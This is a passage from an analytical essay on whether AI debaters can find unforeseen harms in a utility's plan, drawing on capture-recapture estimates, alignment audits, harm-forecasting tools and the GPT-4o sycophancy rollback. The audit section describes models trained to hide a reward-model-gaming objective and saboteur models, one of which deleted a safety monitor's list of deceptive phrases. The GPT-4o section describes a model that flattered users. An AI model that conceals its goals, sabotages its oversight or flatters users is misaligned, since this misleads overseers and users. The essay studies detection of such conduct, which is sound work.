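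The estimate is wrong if planted faults are easier to find than real ones, and Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that they are much easier. If the testers in this example found only 40 per cent of the real faults, the program would have 100 real faults, with 60 still to find.

To plant a harm in a plan, the researchers must first think of it. They could insert lead pipes into 50 plans and find that Alice and Bob notice nearly all of them, but every model has read about lead pipes, so the result would be little evidence that they would notice harm from a new additive. A fairer test would use harms that people discovered after the models' training ended, and give the models only the information available before the discovery. Even then, the test would measure recall only for the kinds of harm that the researchers planted.

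### Estimating the rest from two lists

An overlap estimate uses the harms the debaters find, so nobody has to plant any. The method comes from wildlife research, where biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then catch another group and count how many have marks. If most of the second group have marks, the population is probably small.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain how to apply this to two people who inspect the same piece of software separately. Suppose Alice lists 20 harms and Bob lists 15, with ten on both lists. Bob found half of the harms on Alice's list. If he finds half of all harms, his 15 must be half of 30. In general, for lists of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> with *m* in common, the estimated total is

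$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times15}{10}=30.$$

The two lists together contain 25 different harms, which leaves an estimated five that neither debater has seen.

This reasoning assumes that Bob is no more likely to find a harm that Alice found than one she missed. Suppose the plan has 50 harms. Independent debaters with lists of 20 and 15 would share about six, and the formula would correctly give 50. But if their errors have a correlation of about 0.36, they will share ten. The estimate is then 30, and the utility thinks that five harms remain when there are actually 25. Using one of their probes, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, so this value is not extreme.

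The estimate gets worse as the debaters become more similar. If both list the same 20 harms, the formula gives a total of 20, which implies that they missed none, however many they missed. In self-play, the estimate of missed harms could be lowest when the debaters share the most omissions.

The utility can't tell from the lists alone whether Alice and Bob tend to miss the same harms. The lists give three counts (harms found only by Alice, only by Bob, and by both), but there are four unknowns, which are the total number of harms, each debater's success rate and the correlation. The utility could use a correlation measured in an experiment with planted harms, but the correlation might be higher for the unfamiliar harms that it most wants to count.

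Other mistakes push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading animals' DNA can create "ghost" individuals that researchers never catch again, which makes a population look too large. The same thing happens if Alice writes "the additive attacks iron", Bob writes "the pipes will need early replacement", and nobody realises they mean the same harm. With eight matches instead of ten, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. Adding five imaginary harms to Bob's list would also raise it, from 30 to 40, so somebody has to check every item.

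### What happened in software inspections

Researchers at Bell Labs began using overlap estimates in software inspections in the early 1990s. They did not know the true number of faults, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. This is a weak test, since an inspector who missed a fault is unlikely to object that the estimate is too low.

Briand and colleagues used lists of faults found by software professionals at NASA, who had each read a description of a planned system, such as a cash machine or satellite support software. Each description contained between 15 and 29 known faults and had six to eight readers. The researchers combined the readers' lists into many imaginary inspection teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate of the number of faults with the known total.

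The methods generally estimated too few faults. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues recommended a method that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. The known totals in their study came from mistakes that people had noticed while developing the documents or later in development, so they left out any fault that everyone had missed. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argued that the methods also needed testing on naturally occurring faults before being used in real projects.

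Hard faults can make the formula's estimate too low even when inspectors work independently. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors and 30 faults under 48 sets of conditions. In one, ten faults were easy and 20 were hard, and both inspectors were very capable. Each inspector had a 72 per cent chance of finding each easy fault and an 8 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each would find 8.8 faults, with 5.3 in common. From those averages, the formula estimates a total of about 14.6, less than half the true number. Together the inspectors would have found about 12 different faults, so they would expect two or three more when nearly 18 remained.

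Slow corrosion may well be one of the problems that are hard to find. Alice and Bob could both miss it but find every complaint about price and smell, and the large overlap would suggest that their search was almost complete.

El-Emam and Laitenberger were nevertheless more optimistic than Briand and colleagues about using two inspectors. They recommended Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count, then subtracts one from the result, giving 29.5 in the example with Alice and Bob. They were interested in the simpler question of whether an inspection had found enough faults or somebody should inspect the document again. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 faults but estimate a total of 24, they will think they have found 83 per cent instead of 67. Both figures are above a 57 per cent threshold, so the document goes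 forward either way.

A threshold like that suits software in which most remaining faults are minor and cheap to fix. The water utility could find 24 of plan A's 25 harms and still lose £50 million if the one it missed is the corrosion. An overlap estimate gives the number of unseen harms, but not what they are or how much damage they would do. To estimate that number reasonably accurately, the utility would want at least four separate lists, and four copies of the same model would not search independently.

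## Audits, harm forecasts and a product release where nobody knew what to look for

Auditors, designers and product testers often have to search for faults without a list of what to look for. The cases below show how well people and models do this, but none involved debaters with opposed rewards, so they can't show how much rivalry between debaters would help.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

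In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a version of the company's Claude model with the secret objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, whether or not people would like the results. The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and taught the model that these graders had them. They then trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

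Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and some of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite a long effort. Samuel Marks, one of the study's lead authors, described such audits as taking a few days.

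Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but a later experiment also suggests that questioning alone works poorly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the secretive model from an openly available one. Once the model had been trained to conceal its secret, an automated questioner almost never got it to confess, even when the questioner had been given the secret. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the network that appeared when the model was exploiting the graders' biases. They didn't hold an audit, so they were unsure whether the pattern would have led a team to the answer.

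A debater who reads only plan A and Alice's statements is in much the same position as the fourth team. The utility could give Bob something like the other teams' access by letting him read the drafts, the supplier's letters and the pipe inventory behind the plan. This would help if the danger appeared in those papers. The audited model's training documents described the biases it exploited, but there may be no document that connects the additive with iron.

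### Automated auditors

AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

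If four independent attempts each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. Many agents together therefore did no better than four independent ones could have. Either they kept making the same mistakes, or the step that combined their findings often failed to pick out the right one. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

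Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for any kind of worrying behaviour. It brought out seven of ten behaviours the researchers had planted, producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could make up to ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation, and more than half the time with the best tools. An agent that succeeded half the time and always used all ten guesses could make 19 wrong guesses for every right one. An auditor can follow up that many leads, but Bob can't fit ten guesses into 150 words, and a board might well ignore a warning after hearing 19 false ones.

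The agent often missed behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances. One model enthusiastically praised Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, so an agent that talked to it as an ordinary user never saw the behaviour. The most successful tools used another model to write a wide variety of prompts. Some came from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which made the difference in treatment obvious.

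The corrosion also appears only in particular circumstances, in this case after six years. An auditor can try a thousand imaginary users in an afternoon, but Bob can't wait six years to see what happens, so he has to work it out from chemistry.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that shifts a model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. With it, the agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours in two groups of AuditBench models, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. These were models of the easier kind, which had learned their behaviour from specially written documents. Before they were trained to conceal that behaviour, such models confessed to it on about half of the prompts that asked about it, so they evidently had some knowledge of it. A tool like this might get Alice to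 disclose the corrosion, but only if she knew about it.

Auditors can test a model only in the situations they think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a small part of the model on examples of a behaviour, which reveals whether the model already had it, even if nobody has found the situation that triggers it. But someone still has to suspect the behaviour to supply the examples.

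### Knowing that there is something to find

In most of these games, the auditors knew that something was wrong with the model, so a team that had found nothing after two days had good reason to keep looking. But when Bob finds nothing wrong with plan A, the plan may be sound, and a debater with limited room to reason will move on to the price. The audits' success rates may therefore overstate how often a debater would find a fault that was equally hard to spot.

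*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Bob's situation because it included models with no sabotage to find. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two that it had not trained to do this. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, and a researcher used the results to classify all five correctly within the two hours allowed. He was more than 97 per cent sure that each saboteur was one, and put the probability below 50 per cent for each of the two harmless models.

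The agent's reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but these findings were lost when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Something similar could happen in a debate if Bob noted the corrosion in his private reasoning but left it out when he cut his critique to the word limit. A developer who read that reasoning might find the warning.

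This audit was still easier than Bob's task because the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, deleted the list of deceptive phrases the monitor was meant to detect. A slow chemical reaction gives a critic no such obvious clue. As with the planted harms discussed earlier, all these audits measure success only on faults that the researchers could think of.

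### Listing the harms of a planned system

People who forecast the harms of a planned system have a task more like Bob's, because nobody has planted a fault and the consequences lie in the future. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that generates such forecasts. The tool pairs each group of people a system might affect with each way the system might go wrong. For each pair, it writes the start of a short story, such as one about an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, and asks paid participants or a language model to complete it with a harm.

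For five imaginary systems, this produced 4,113 answers, of which only 7 per cent were nonsense or described no real harm. The volunteers and GPT-3, an early language model, produced similar numbers of harms but different kinds. GPT-3's answers more often involved poor service and harm to people's well-being, while the volunteers' more often involved legal trouble and damaged reputations. For the hiring system, the volunteers' answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and together they covered 13.6. But the combined set contained about twice as many answers, so asking either source again would probably have produced some of that gain.

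The grid also compared a single error with repeated errors, but the kinds of harm that people and GPT-3 described did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions of the story differed by little more than a plural, so the result is only weak evidence that forecasters overlook harms that build up slowly.

*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers reports of past incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms suggested by a language model. Forty-two people listed harms for several planned AI features. Those using the tool or a simpler version of it listed about four more harms than those using a written guide, though many of these came from the model's suggestions. When they later worked without help, those who had used either version of the tool listed 2.4 to 3 more harms than they had at the start, while those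 who had used the guide did not improve.

Before using any tool, most participants first considered how the feature could malfunction. That approach would probably miss the pipe corrosion, because the additive may still treat the water perfectly. After using Farsight, more of them considered people affected indirectly and "cascading" harms, which result from other harms or occur even when a system works as intended. One participant realised that a company using a biased filter on job applications could lose money in the long run by rejecting good candidates. This suggests that prompting people can help them notice indirect harms they would otherwise overlook.

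Seven raters scored the 989 listed harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Farsight's finding that the extra harms were about as likely and as severe as the others therefore means little. A debate judge would have the same difficulty deciding which of Bob's warnings deserved attention.

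One participant said that developers have few incentives to think about harms. A critic rewarded for finding harms would have one, but the study did not test this.

More recent tools draw more heavily on past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a planned product with the most relevant of 2,034 recorded incidents. The tool began with eight considerations, and after feedback from 21 users the researchers added 13 more, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and how a risk spreads. So the original list had left out considerations that users readily noticed. The tool can suggest only harms that have already happened.

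A language model preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a simpler system in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 91.4 per cent after the additions. The researchers also tested the original version on products from a later period and got a similar result. That test also measured the model's preferences and did not check whether the products later caused the predicted harms.

These studies sorted harms by type, likelihood or severity, so they don't show what share would take years to appear. Researchers seem to have neglected long-term harms. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) found no existing method that explicitly dealt with the long-term effects of a model's answers. It introduced 100 requests that look innocent but could lead to harm once somebody acts on the answer. A tool described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) has a model suggest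 one risk at a time in under ten words, using six fixed categories. "Corrodes iron pipes after six years" would fit, but the model isn't instructed to think about what happens later.

### Comparing forecasts with recorded harms

A long list of possible harms is useful only if it includes the ones that happen. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,863 risks that developers had listed for their models and 967 risks from researchers' frameworks with 869 recorded incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems, while researchers focused on effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in practice. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on how people behave.

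The categories that researchers emphasised accounted for fewer than 15 per cent of the incidents. But the incident database relies on news reports, which favour sudden harms with an obvious cause. Damage that builds up over years may go unreported for a long time, so researchers who correctly predicted it could look wrong.

The developers' lists also show that people can easily ignore a request to name risks. Of 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, about 85 per cent had nothing substantive in that section, and most of these still contained the unedited template.

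Companies registered with the US securities regulator must tell investors about important risks, and can be held liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) took 1,901 incidents involving these companies' AI systems and checked whether each company had already disclosed that type of risk.

| Kind of incident | Number | Company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand |
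|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 62% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation | 169 | 1% |
| All incidents | 1,901 | 45% |

This is a generous test because it uses only 24 broad types of risk, so a general warning about inaccurate output counts even if the company had no idea what would go wrong. But the companies were writing for investors, so they may have foreseen harms to other people and left them out.

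What companies do after an incident helps to show whether they had failed to disclose a risk because they didn't know about it or because they lacked an incentive. In 1,049 cases, a company had not disclosed the type of risk before the harm occurred. Companies disclosed it afterwards in only 9 per cent of these cases, although by then they could have learned of the harm from public reports. Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose harms mainly when those harms could cost them money. The gap between system failures and harms to society also appears within the same companies, at 52 percentage points among the 13 that had both kinds of incident.

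This fits the economic models, in which people report bad news when they gain from it. A critic of a company's plan could have a reason to mention harm to the public even when the company has none, if the judge cared about more than the company's profits.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before the release:

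| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of behaviour and ability | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the pre-release checks did not yet include that work. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. The testers who were uneasy did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results,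 and it released the update.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a trial that measured how much they liked the model was poorly suited to revealing the fault. Similarly, each small change in the maintenance plan would pass a debate on its own.

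If OpenAI had held a debate about whether to release the update, with Bob as critic, the test results alone would have given him little evidence against it, since most of them were good. He would have needed to talk to the updated model and think of posing as, for example, a user who was angry or about to make a rash decision. He could then have shown the judge the old and new models' answers side by side, so that the judge could check the testers' vague unease against examples. He would also have needed a reward for stopping the release, and a judge who gave a few troubling conversations more weight than favourable averages.

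Two updates trained on the same user ratings might have missed the problem in a debate, and a copy of the updated model acting as critic might have missed it too. Similarly, a debate over two plans that share the additive might not reveal the corrosion.

The case shows that an organisation can know about a type of harm and still release a product without testing for it, but not how often this happens or how often a critic would prevent it. OpenAI wrote its account after learning what had gone wrong. It does not report how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off to someone, so it is hard to know how much weight to give such impressions.

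The sycophancy also appeared much faster than the corrosion would. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Some of its effects may have been slower, and two days of monitoring could hardly reveal a gradual increase in emotional reliance. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

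OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the earlier model. The utility could stop using the additive just as quickly, but it would still have to replace any pipes that had already corroded. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases based on testers' judgments, even when user trials look good. The utility's board would need a similar rule for weighing Bob's warning against Alice's two-year trial.
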